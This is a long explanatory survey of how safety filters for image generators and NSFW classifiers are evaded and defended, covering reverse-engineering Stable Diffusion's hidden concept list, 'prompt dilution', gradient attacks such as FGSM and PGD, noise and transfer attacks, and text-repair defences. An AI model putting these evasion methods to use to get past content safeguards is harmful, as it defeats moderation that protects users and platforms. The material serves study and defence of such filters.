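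The team's dictionary combined the 10,000 most common English words with lists of obscenities, body parts and popular Reddit forums. They also needed the exact version of CLIP that the developers had used, which was undocumented but appeared in unmerged code changes. They then ran CLIP's text encoder on every entry. If the result had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored concept, they had identified that concept.

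CLIP made the search easier than an attack on real hashes because it gives similar phrases similar embeddings. A good hash function gives similar passwords completely different results, so a near miss reveals nothing. When no single word matched exactly, the program listed the ten closest, and the researchers could sometimes guess a two-word phrase by combining them. Checking the whole dictionary took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

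The search recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. The best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. Two of the three special-care concepts matched exactly, and the third had a similarity of 0.94.

After the paper came out, Rando and colleagues learned that the list was already online in plain text, in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that compiled Stable Diffusion's training images. Nothing linked to it, and the developers had not mentioned it when asked directly about the hidden concepts. The list confirmed that the search had worked and gave the exact wording of the phrases the team had only guessed. It also contained five special-care concepts, while the filter has three, and the team could not explain the difference.

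### What the list left out

All 17 concepts were sexual, including "nude", "sexual", "nsfw", "uncensored" and several cruder words. The filter blocked none of the violent images that Rando and colleagues generated. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI's image generator DALL·E prohibited at the time.

The model's documentation, which Boykis quotes, lists "egregious violence and gore" as misuse, but nothing in the filter enforced this rule.

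Violent images pass this filter unaltered, so no evasion is needed. A developer can address that gap by adding concepts for violence to the filter's list, but a longer list doesn't fix dilution, described below. An overall error rate combines failures of both kinds. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), for example, the filter flagged only 40 per cent of the images that people had marked as unsafe, but some of those images showed violence or stereotypes, which it was never built to detect.

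Hiding the list misled people about what it covered. Under natolambert's addition to the documentation, another user asked for at least broad hints about "what is detected besides nudity". Besides nudity, the filter detected only other sexual content. A company that built a children's drawing app or a classroom tool on Stable Diffusion could also have assumed that the filter covered more, and seen no need to add one for violence.

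### Dilution

The filter mainly targeted nudity and blocked many prompts that asked for it directly. Rando and colleagues found that prompts describing a busier scene often got through. One such prompt produced explicit images that passed the filter about half the time. They called this method "prompt dilution" and attributed its success to CLIP's use of a single embedding to represent the whole image. When only part of the image is explicit, that embedding can lie quite far from the embedding of the word "nudity".

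A toy example in two dimensions shows the geometry. Let u be a vector of length 1 that stands for the forbidden concept, and b a vector of length 1 that stands for everything else in the picture. The two are perpendicular, which means that the rest of the picture has nothing to do with the concept. An image containing both has the vector

u + βb

where β is the amount of unrelated content. The dot product of u with u + βb is 1, whatever the value of β, because u · u = 1 and u · b = 0. The length of u is 1, and by Pythagoras the length of u + βb is √(1 + β²). The cosine similarity is therefore

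cos(u + βb, u) = 1 / √(1 + β²)

Suppose the toy filter blocks anything above 0.4.

| β | Amount of forbidden content | Similarity to the concept | Blocked at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.32 | no |

The forbidden content is the same in every row. The cosine similarity still falls because it depends only on the vector's direction, and the unrelated content turns the vector away from u.

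Harmless padding also worked on the text classifiers of 2018, but neutral words don't change the score of a classifier that adds up word weights. Neutral content is enough to lower a cosine similarity. The filter can't avoid this by measuring the absolute amount of u, because CLIP scales all embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, which discards that information.

Kang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something like the toy example in CLIP itself. They prove that in any CLIP-like space that represents basic image content correctly, the embedding of an image with two objects must be a weighted sum of the two objects' embeddings. If the same holds for n equally prominent and unrelated objects, the image's similarity to each one is 1/√n, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.32 for ten, matching the second and fourth rows of the table. Their proof concerns an idealised space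 with a limited set of clearly distinct objects. Real concepts overlap, and the real filter's similarities are much lower, so the calculation explains why dilution happens but can't predict how much detail it takes.

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke CLIP embeddings down into the concepts they contained and found that the embeddings also favour large objects near the centre of the picture. Moving a dog from the middle of an image to its edge removed "dog" from the main concepts, though a person would still notice the dog at once.

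Dilution in the filter is better supported by theory than by direct evidence. Rando and colleagues tried only a few requests, say their analysis is not exhaustive, and did not measure how the similarity changed as a scene became busier. In a crowded scene, the explicit part is usually smaller and may be less detailed, so some of the images that passed may also have been less explicit. Separating the two effects would require keeping the explicit part identical and changing only its surroundings. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) later cited dilution to explain images that the filter missed, but did not test it this way either.

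Dilution also differs from attacks that change the pixels of a finished image, because the user changes only the prompt. Stable Diffusion then has to generate an image that is explicit but contains enough other detail to pass the filter. The user doesn't need to know the filter's code or its list.

Rando and colleagues suggested cutting each image into parts and checking every part separately. In the toy example, this would remove b from the calculation and bring the similarity back to 1. Yuan and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2018 to detect altered sexual advertisements, with a program that examined each person in an image separately. The Stable Diffusion team could also fine-tune CLIP so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding, or check the prompt as well as the image, as DALL·E did. Lowering the thresholds would catch more diluted images, but the filter was already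 blocking harmless ones.

### Harmless images that the filter blocked

Rando and colleagues found one such case by chance when they asked for harmless pictures of Donald Trump in swimwear and the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced his name with that of Joe Biden or the actress Penélope Cruz, or with "a man" or "a woman". All the blocked pictures shown in the paper were above the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+".

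Fifteen images are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The contrast with the other names is more informative. Since the clothing and setting were the same, the most likely explanation is that CLIP had learned to associate this particular person with the label "nsfw". One possible reason is that people online often use that label for things other than nudity, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

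Kazemi and colleagues found stronger associations of this kind for women. They used inversion, which starts from random noise and changes the image step by step until its CLIP embedding matches that of a chosen phrase. The resulting image gives an idea of what CLIP associates with the phrase. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 94 of 100 images generated this way from one actress's name, and several of the words closest to her name in CLIP's space were sexual. The filter flagged far fewer images when the team repeated the test with a CLIP model trained on a different collection of web images, so the associations probably come from the training data.

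These are not false positive rates for ordinary photographs, because the inverted images were made to score well with CLIP and some of them did show nudity. The filter is also built on CLIP, so a flag could reflect either what the image showed or an association shared by the two models. Even so, a filter that uses CLIP to compare images with words inherits whatever CLIP has learned about those words, including associations between certain people and sex.

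Other blocked images are harder to explain. Boykis received a black square in place of a picture of dolphins, and abstract images that a Twitter user shared matched the concept "nude". The software doesn't tell ordinary users which concept an image matched, but Rando and colleagues published a tool that does. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which presents a method for steering image generators away from inappropriate content, doesn't use the filter in its evaluation because the filter has a high false positive rate.

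### The dispute over hiding the list

Rando and colleagues argued that Stability AI and its partners should have documented the filter openly. They cited the principle, followed by cryptographers since the nineteenth century, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. With a public list of blocked concepts, companies building on Stable Diffusion could have seen what the filter missed and added their own protection, and outsiders could have helped improve the filter. They also worried that developers could use hidden concepts for censorship, since nobody can tell from the numbers whether a filter blocks nudity or a political symbol.

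The researchers shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and with the people who had added the model to Hugging Face's library. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues thought this was a valid point but that the disadvantages outweighed it.

The developers replied that they hid the list to protect users from crude language, but the reason given in the model's documentation was to hinder reverse engineering. They may have had both reasons. However, hiding the list was not necessary to protect users from crude language. One sentence stating that the filter covers only nudity and sexual acts would have told companies what they needed to know without printing any obscenities, and the full list could have gone on a separate page with a warning.

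Hiding the words did very little to prevent evasion. The embeddings and thresholds were public, so an attacker could already calculate how close any image came to being blocked, and dilution worked even for people who knew nothing about either. Secrecy mainly hindered developers trying to work out what the filter covered.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a company keeps the whole filter on its own servers, because attackers then can't run it themselves. Rando and colleagues objected to secrecy in this case too, criticising OpenAI for describing DALL·E's filter only in general terms. But a company can tell users which categories it blocks without publishing the numbers behind them.

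The team also recommended a public record of known failures, like the software vulnerability databases used in security engineering, and a named contact for people who find new failures. They criticised the speed of the release. Stability AI announced a limited release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the filter only three days before the public release, which left outside researchers almost no time to test it.

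### What became of the filter

Rando and colleagues expected that removing explicit images from the training data would work much better than any filter on the output. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2, using an NSFW detector from LAION. According to the model's documentation, as Microsoft Azure reproduces it, the developers set a "conservative" threshold of 0.1 for the detector's estimated probability that an image was unsafe.

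That setting removed many harmless pictures too. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the detector "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company made the detector less strict and continued training the model to produce version 2.1. Wrongly removing thousands of pictures from the training data makes the model worse for everyone who uses it, so false positives do more harm at this stage than in an output filter, where a wrongly blocked picture means one user has to try again.

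The old filter was not part of the standard setup for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on Hugging Face, but users could still add it. The answer to samulik's question, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, was to do so by hand. Hugging Face's standard setup for a later model, Stable Diffusion XL, also leaves the filter out, according to the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*. Anyone running these models on their own computer can therefore generate images without having an output filter to evade.

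Stability AI now uses different safeguards for its downloadable models and its online services. According to *Stable Safety*, it filters the training data of the models it develops alone, and checks prompts and outputs in its hosted applications. Its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 adds that the company built its own text filters and NSFW image classifiers for those services and fine-tunes models before release to reduce harmful output. The documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5, in Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 large*, advises developers to run their own tests and add protections suited to their product, and makes clear, as the 2022 documentation did not, that the built-in protections may not be enough.

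Some large commercial services have replaced the word-list comparison with a model that interprets the image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several layers of checks. A language model first decides whether the request breaks the rules. A second model, trained to reason about the user's intent and OpenAI's policies, then checks all text and images that go into the image generator, as well as the finished picture. The rules cover violence, hate, self-harm and extremism as well as sexual content.

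OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the better of its two image models, 0.52 per cent of the sexual prompts and 0.64 per cent of the violent ones would have led to an unsafe image reaching the user. The checks had to stop a larger share of the sexual prompts, because the image generator produced a safe picture for only 10.4 per cent of them, compared with 83.1 per cent of the violent ones. Among the prompts that did not end in a safe picture, the checks missed about 1 in 170 of the sexual ones and 1 in 26 of the violent ones. The system card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, so a few images may account for the difference. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a later system card, for version 2.6.

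The older design remains in use elsewhere. *Mirage* (2026), a study of attacks on image filters, lists comparing images with stored CLIP concepts among the existing ways to check generated pictures. With a hosted service, though, outsiders may learn only whether it accepted or rejected a picture. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how its checks respond to a crowded scene, or search a dictionary for what they leave out, as Rando and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion's filter for less than a dollar.

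## Controlled attacks on nudity and NSFW image classifiers

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the score, then change all of an image's pixels at once to move the score in the desired direction. Researchers did this to several downloadable NSFW classifiers in studies from 2024 and 2025. People could still see what the altered pictures showed, but the strongest attacks made the standard classifiers misclassify almost every image. The same classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered images, which matters beyond moderation because researchers use them to judge whether image generators are safe.

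### NudeNet, Q16 and the LAION detector

NudeNet is an open-source project with two kinds of model. One classifies whole images, and the other detects body parts and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, so the user has to decide which body parts count as nudity and what confidence to require. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested a whole-image version that NudeNet's developers had trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images.

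Q16 and the LAION detector instead build on CLIP, the model behind Stable Diffusion's filter. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with two reference embeddings, one for "morally positive" and one for "morally negative" content. The developers tuned these references until they separated the two kinds of image in a set of labelled photographs, so they don't correspond to particular words. Q16 responds to harm, inequality and degradation, but Qu and colleagues interpret its documentation as saying that it doesn't cover sexual content. Researchers therefore often run it together with NudeNet and treat an image as unsafe if either model flags it.

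The LAION detector feeds CLIP's embedding into a small classifier that LAION trained on 240,000 images. LAION later used the detector to remove 176 million images, about 3 per cent, from its LAION-5B collection, as Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. This use gives people a reason to attack it, because anyone who wants an explicit image to enter someone else's dataset or website has to get it past the filter, whereas they could switch off a filter on their own computer.

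### Errors on unaltered images

Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images by searching LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, for 158 keywords related to 11 kinds of forbidden content. Three of the researchers labelled the images and discarded 2,786 that they could not judge. That left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for sexual content.

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
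|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded, trained only on generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NudeNet and the LAION detector were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded showed the opposite pattern. Many of the generated images that NudeNet and the LAION detector missed showed nudity in the style of a painting or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the errors, researchers altered images that the classifiers had recognised, adding increasing amounts of an oil-painting style or more grid cells. Accuracy generally fell as either increased. The test used only 17 original images and the 153 variations that remained after the researchers removed those whose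 content had changed.

Some of these errors are arguable, because the team counted painted nudes as unsafe regardless of style, while some moderation rules may allow them. Agreement between the annotators was also only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The LAION detector did far better in the study by Croce and colleagues, where it caught 99.6 per cent of unsafe images and passed 98.2 per cent of safe ones. They tested it on images from the "porn" and "neutral" classes of a public dataset, and none from the suggestive class in between. A detector can therefore look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on how many borderline images the test includes.

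Hateful images were harder to classify than sexual ones. Q16 missed 30.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent of the safe images in that category. GPT-4V missed 14.4 per cent but wrongly flagged 42.5 per cent. Both models missed the same 58 hateful images, including some with neo-Nazi tattoos.

### How a gradient attack works

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each usually between 0 and 255. Like HotFlip, which replaced characters in text, the attack uses the gradient of the classifier's loss L. Here the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each of these numbers would move the output further from the correct label y. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every number by the same amount in the harmful direction:

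x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change (+1 or −1). The limit ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3 per cent of the range. A pixel with the values (200, 140, 120) might become (208, 132, 128), which is hard to notice.

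Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a toy classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum s into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). An explicit image has a sum of 2.2 and a score of 0.90. The attack moves every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the sum, so the total change is

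150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

The sum falls to −2.5 and the score to 0.07. If the changes had the same size but random directions, most would cancel out. The sum would typically move by about 0.012, almost 400 times less, and the score would stay at 0.90.

Real classifiers are not simple sums, so the best direction changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

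x(k+1) = clip[ x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(k), y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. If a colour value started at 120 and has reached 131, the program resets it to 128. A third method, DeepFool, looks for the nearest point at which the classifier changes its decision.

Attacks on text often destroy the meaning they are supposed to preserve. This is much less of a problem for images, because limiting the change in each pixel value to an amount such as 8/255 leaves the picture looking almost the same.

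### Robust accuracy in UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues ran all three attacks with ε = 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps and about a third of the limit in the example above. For each classifier, they drew three random samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly and measured its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly after the attack. They also tested random noise of the same size. The table below shows the results for real images, and its final column averages the three attacks, leaving out the noise.

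| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Published average | Average without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 | 0.22 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 | 0.22 |
| LAION detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.34 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 | 0.07 |
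| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 | 0.42 |

The first five are conventional classifiers. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are open vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. The published averages across real and generated images range from 0.29 to 0.51 for the conventional classifiers and from 0.56 to 0.73 for the vision-language models.

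The published averages make the conventional classifiers look far more robust than they were. A quarter of each average comes from random noise, which barely affected them, as expected from the toy example. An attacker would also choose the most effective method available, and PGD left every conventional classifier with a robust accuracy of at most 0.003.

The vision-language models held up better than the conventional classifiers, but by less than their averages suggest. DeepFool reduced InstructBLIP to 0.163 on real images. PGD nearly always succeeded against the conventional classifiers but did worse than DeepFool against both vision-language models. The team's version of PGD may have been poorly suited to models that answer in words, in which case a better attack would lower the figures further. The attack program had to push these models towards a written answer such as "unsafe", and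 a second language model then decided whether the answer had changed.

NudeNet had the lowest average, mainly because it did much worse than the others against FGSM. Qu and colleagues attribute this to NudeNet being trained from scratch, while the others build on large pre-trained models. This is plausible, but NudeNet was the only classifier in the test trained from scratch, and it also used a different network design. The CLIP-based classifiers also had no real advantage under PGD, and one of them, Stable Diffusion's filter, did worse than NudeNet under DeepFool.

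Most of the classifiers were easier to attack with generated images than with real ones. The largest fall in average robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points. The classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images, so a smaller perturbation was enough to change the decision.

These figures do not translate directly into false negative rates, because the samples included safe images that the attack made look unsafe, which is not evasion, as well as unsafe images that it made look safe. The samples also left out every image that the classifier misclassified before the attack.

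The team then fine-tuned LLaVA on its own labelled images to produce a moderation model called PerspectiveVision, which is related to Jigsaw's service only by name and inspiration. Its average robust accuracy was 0.952 on images from the same collection and 0.912 on a separate set of generated images. Even under PGD alone, it scored 0.926 and 0.886. This is a surprisingly large gain from training on ordinary, unattacked images. The result needs testing with other attacks, because a model can appear robust when its gradients have become less useful to the attack program, even though changes that would fool it still exist.

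### An attack on the LAION detector

Croce and colleagues tested the two directions of attack separately, using the larger limit of 8/255. With white-box access to the whole LAION detector, they reduced its accuracy on unsafe images from 99.6 per cent to zero.

They then tried a weaker attacker, who has the public CLIP encoder but not the small classifier that LAION added to it. This attacker can't calculate how to lower the detector's score. Instead, the program took 16 harmless images and altered the unsafe one until its embedding lay close to theirs. It minimised the sum of

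| u − v |² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

where u is the embedding of the altered image, v is the embedding of a harmless one, and both have length 1. Making this distance small is the same as making the cosine similarity large. The detector then caught only 28.2 per cent of the unsafe images. Keeping the final classifier secret therefore gave limited protection, because a classifier that reads only the embedding cannot recognise nudity that no longer shows up there.

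The researchers wanted to know whether a better encoder would help. They used a form of adversarial training called FARE, which needs no labels. During training, a program searches for the small change δ that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the one the original encoder gave the unaltered image. Training then reduces that distance:

loss = max over |δ| ≤ ε of | original(x) − new(x + δ) |²

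The new encoder learns to give an image and its altered copies nearly the same embedding. Its embeddings of ordinary images stay close to the original's, so it can replace CLIP in existing software. The team trained it on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, half the size of those in the later test.

One detector used an ordinary CLIP encoder, and another used the robust version of the same encoder. Each compared a new image's embedding with the stored embeddings of 500 safe and 500 unsafe images, and gave the new image the label of its closest match. All the attacks in the table used knowledge of the encoder but not of the stored images or the LAION classifier.

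| Detector | Unsafe images caught | Safe images passed | Unsafe images caught under attack | Safe images passed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 98.2% | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP, closest match | 99.4% | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP, closest match | 98.4% | 92.2% | 82.8% | 56.4% |
| LAION detector plus robust CLIP | 99.8% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 9.3% |

The robust encoder raised the share of attacked images that the closest-match detector caught from 4.2 to 82.8 per cent. On unaltered images, its main drawback was more false positives. Out of 1,000 safe images, the detector wrongly flagged 46 with the ordinary encoder and 78 with the robust one, compared with 18 for the LAION detector. Robust training does not explain all of the gap between 18 and 78, because the closest-match detectors had less than 1 per cent as many labelled images as the LAION detector.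 The robust encoder also missed 16 of every 1,000 unsafe images, while the ordinary one missed 6. In other tests, the robust encoders were also less accurate than the originals at classifying unaltered images of everyday objects.

The combined system in the last row flags an image if either detector does. An evader has to fool both with the same changes, so the system caught at least 91 per cent of the attacked images. But it also wrongly flagged 104 of every 1,000 ordinary safe images. Someone trying to get a safe image blocked has to fool only one detector, and under that kind of attack the system passed only 9.3 per cent of safe images. Croce and colleagues consider the extra false positives acceptable for cleaning a dataset, where losing a harmless picture matters less than keeping an explicit one. A social network would have to explain these errors to the people whose pictures it blocked.

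The 82.8 per cent should be compared with 28.2 per cent, or with 4.2 per cent for the ordinary version of the same encoder. The zero for the LAION detector is not comparable, because the attacker in that test knew everything about the target. An attacker who also had the 1,000 stored images could probably get more images past the robust detector. The team checked that its encoders' apparent robustness was not just a failure of the attack program. In related tests on image similarity, running the attack for longer made little difference, a method that uses no gradients did no better, and large enough changes always succeeded, as expected of a working attack.

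### Visible noise

Enough random noise can also hide nudity from a detector. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to generated images and recorded NudeNet's confidence that the images contained nudity.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | NudeNet's confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the strongest noise typically shifts each value by about 38 of the 255 steps in its range. That is roughly fifteen times the limit in UnsafeBench, where random noise changed almost nothing, and it would make a picture visibly grainy. An attacker can add this noise without knowing anything about the classifier. Poor picture quality did not deter the advertisers on Chinese sites, who often added noise to their images.

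The researchers ran this test to learn how far they could trust NudeNet as a guide while training an image generator, not to evade it. They reported confidence scores rather than the share of images that would have passed, and did not ask people whether the noisy images were still recognisable. The drop in confidence shows that NudeNet is sensitive to poor image quality, which can also come from a bad camera or heavy compression. A gradient attack, by contrast, leaves the picture clear and works only because someone calculated the change for a particular model.

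### Hosted services and phones

Google's SafeSearch service labels images for adult, spoof, medical, violent and "racy" content. Microsoft's older image moderation service covers adult and racy content. Qu and colleagues describe both services but did not test them, and they left GPT-4V out of their gradient attacks because its gradients are not public. Croce and colleagues likewise attacked models whose weights they had. Neither study gives a success rate for a hosted service or for the nudity detectors built into some phones, and a rate of nearly 100 per cent against NudeNet does not show how often attacks on those systems would succeed.

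An attacker might still apply these methods to a hosted service in two ways. If the service uses a public encoder and the attacker knows or guesses which one, an attack on that encoder could transfer, as it did to the LAION detector. Otherwise, the attacker can run a black-box search like the ones used on text, which needs repeated queries that the provider can count and limit. The alteration also has to survive any resizing and compression before the image reaches the classifier.

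The altered advertisements got past Google's and Baidu's detectors in real use in 2018. The changes were crude and visible, and those versions of the detectors are now eight years old, so this evidence does not show how current versions would respond to either visible distortion or a calculated change.

### Classifiers as graders

Researchers also use NudeNet and similar models to evaluate methods for safe image generation. Many teams try to make a generator "unlearn" nudity by changing its weights, or steer it away from nudity during generation. They then generate thousands of images, run a detector on them and report the share it flags. Explicit images that the detector misses make the safety method look more effective than it is.

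Evaluation becomes circular when the detector used to test a generator also guides its training. Koma and colleagues used NudeNet's confidence scores to find the random starting points from which a generator still produced nudity, and concentrated the training on those. A generator trained this way could learn to avoid nudity or to produce nudity that NudeNet doesn't detect, and NudeNet's scores can't distinguish the two. The team therefore used a different classifier, Open-NSFW2, for its main results, but also reported NudeNet's results and asked five people to label images.

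The table shows the share of images in which each grader detected nudity. ESD, ACE, Receler, EAP and UCE are unlearning methods, and "guided" marks versions trained using NudeNet.

| Generator | Open-NSFW2 | NudeNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.2% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 33.5% | 17.2% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 28.6% | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Receler | 17.3% | 6.3% | 33.0% |
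| ACE | 12.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 12.8% | 5.3% | 24.0% |
| Receler, guided | 8.2% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| ESD, guided | 5.0% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

People rated images from 100 prompts and the classifiers graded images from 200, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but the gaps are large. NudeNet's rate was three-quarters of the human rate for the original generator but less than a fifth of it for Receler. Unlearning may remove the most obvious nudity first and leave the kinds that NudeNet is worst at detecting, or people may have counted partial nudity that is not on NudeNet's list. A reader who saw only NudeNet's column would conclude that Receler had almost eliminated nudity, but people found it in a third of Receler's images.

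The graders agreed much more about which methods worked best. NudeNet and people ranked the five unguided methods in the same order, and Open-NSFW2 ranked them in nearly the same order. They disagreed about how much the guided training helped. It reduced Receler's failures by 59 per cent according to NudeNet, 53 per cent according to Open-NSFW2 and 34 per cent according to people, as one would expect if the generator had partly learned to score well with its guide. But for ESD, people saw the largest improvement of all, 89 per cent, so the guide did not consistently inflate the results.

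An imperfect detector may do less damage when it is used to guide ESD than when it is used to grade the results. When the team added the strongest noise to the training images to make NudeNet less reliable, guided ESD still produced fewer failures than the unguided version (308 of 4,000 images, compared with 510). Guidance only requires the detector to pick out the worse images more often than not, whereas any mistakes it makes in grading directly affect the published figure.

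Graders also differ in what they detect. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) generated images from innocent-looking prompts meant to produce sexual, violent, hateful or stereotyped pictures. The average attack success rate was 31 per cent as measured by NudeNet, 36 per cent by Stable Diffusion's filter and 12 per cent by Q16. Much of the difference presumably comes from scope, since NudeNet detects only nudity, which Q16 does not cover. A paper that reported only the rate from Stable Diffusion's filter could make the same attack look three times as successful as a paper that reported only the rate from Q16.

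Even two papers that both use NudeNet may not measure the same thing. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) sets NudeNet's threshold at 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and at 0.6 for a newer generator, FLUX.1, in each case to match earlier work. An image in which NudeNet is 50 per cent confident of an exposed body part therefore counts as a failure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a success for FLUX.1. The paper also uses two versions of NudeNet with different lists of body parts. The list for one set of test prompts covers genitals, the anus and female breasts. The list for three other sets adds buttocks and male chests, so a picture of a shirtless man can count as nudity in those three sets but not in the first.

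Jain and colleagues used the same settings for every method within each test, so their comparisons between methods are fair. The failure rates are harder to compare across tests or papers. They used Q16 to detect violence, but describe detector-based evaluation as noisy and treat the violence figures as only indicative. Q16 detected violence in 50.0 per cent of the images produced with their method and in at least 80 per cent of those from most of the others.

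## Tests of defences

Developers can try to stop evasion by restoring altered text before it reaches the classifier, changing how the classifier processes text, or limiting what users can do and what they can learn about the classifier. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but usually against attacks built before the defence existed, which can make a weak defence look perfect.

Testing a defence only on the old attack can make it look better than it is, as the toy classifier that adds up word weights shows. It gives "you are an idiiot" a score of only 0.31, because "idiiot" is outside its vocabulary. If the developer adds that spelling with the same weight as "idiot", the score rises to 0.90 and the defence succeeds completely in a test on the old attack. But "iidiot" is still an unknown word, so a comment containing it still scores 0.31, and an attacker who knows about the repair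 will switch spellings. In a useful test, the attacker can search again with the defence in place, preferably knowing how it works. The defence should also be tested on acceptable content, because a program that flagged everything would stop every attack.

### Restoring text before classification

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built a filter in response to the 2017 attack on Perspective. The filter searches each comment for variants of listed insults, allowing for look-alike characters, repeated letters, and spaces or punctuation inside a word. It replaces each match with the plain spelling, such as "idiots" for "!d10ts", and then passes the comment to Perspective.

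They made 1,000 versions of each of 24 toxic comments at a moderate level of alteration, and another 1,000 at a level that changed nearly every letter of the insults. Without the filter, the average score fell to about 0.5 or lower for most comments. With it, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for 21 of the 24 comments at the moderate level and 20 at the higher one. The largest remaining drop was 0.26, and every average stayed above 0.7. The filter almost doubled the processing time.

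The filter had an unusual advantage because its word list came from the same 24 comments used to test it. The researchers had scored each word in those comments and listed the ones above 0.5, so the list already contained the insults the filter had to find. They left swapped letters for future work, although "stuipd" had already evaded Perspective. Nobody tried to get around the filter, but a writer who knew how it worked could have chosen an insult that was not on the list.

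A second filter deleted negated insults such as "not idiots", which brought the scores of most of the 24 negated comments below 0.5. This reduced one kind of false positive, but the study did not test the spelling repair on acceptable comments, where it could create new false positives. The researchers suggested adding accented letters to the look-alikes. The filter would then match the listed term "a moron" in the Spanish sentence "Voy a Morón" ("I'm going to Morón", a city in Argentina).

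Correcting disguised spellings can also distort dialect. "Eejit", a form of "idiot" in Ireland and Scotland, is often affectionate, and standardising the spelling would probably raise the comment's toxicity score. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) gives the example of "duck", which can be a disguised obscenity or a bird, so a repair program has to consider the surrounding words. The paper's table of look-alikes includes "Я" as a disguise for "R", but "Я" is an ordinary letter in Russian and the word for "I", so replacing it with "R" everywhere would damage Russian text.

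Repairs designed for English may also miss disguises in other languages. Li, Du and colleagues argue in *TEXTSHIELD* (2020) that existing English defences did not work for Chinese because of the language's variety, and they propose a system that uses machine translation. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) provides altered versions of toxic and neutral texts. One of its tasks is to restore the neutral texts, which lets researchers check whether a repair damages harmless writing.

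*ReCAST* (2026), a method for classifying disguised text messages, first trains a small model to locate each disguise, name its type and restore the original wording. It then trains the model to judge the message's risk. In use, the model judges the altered message directly, which avoids the delay of restoring the text first.

### Models that read characters

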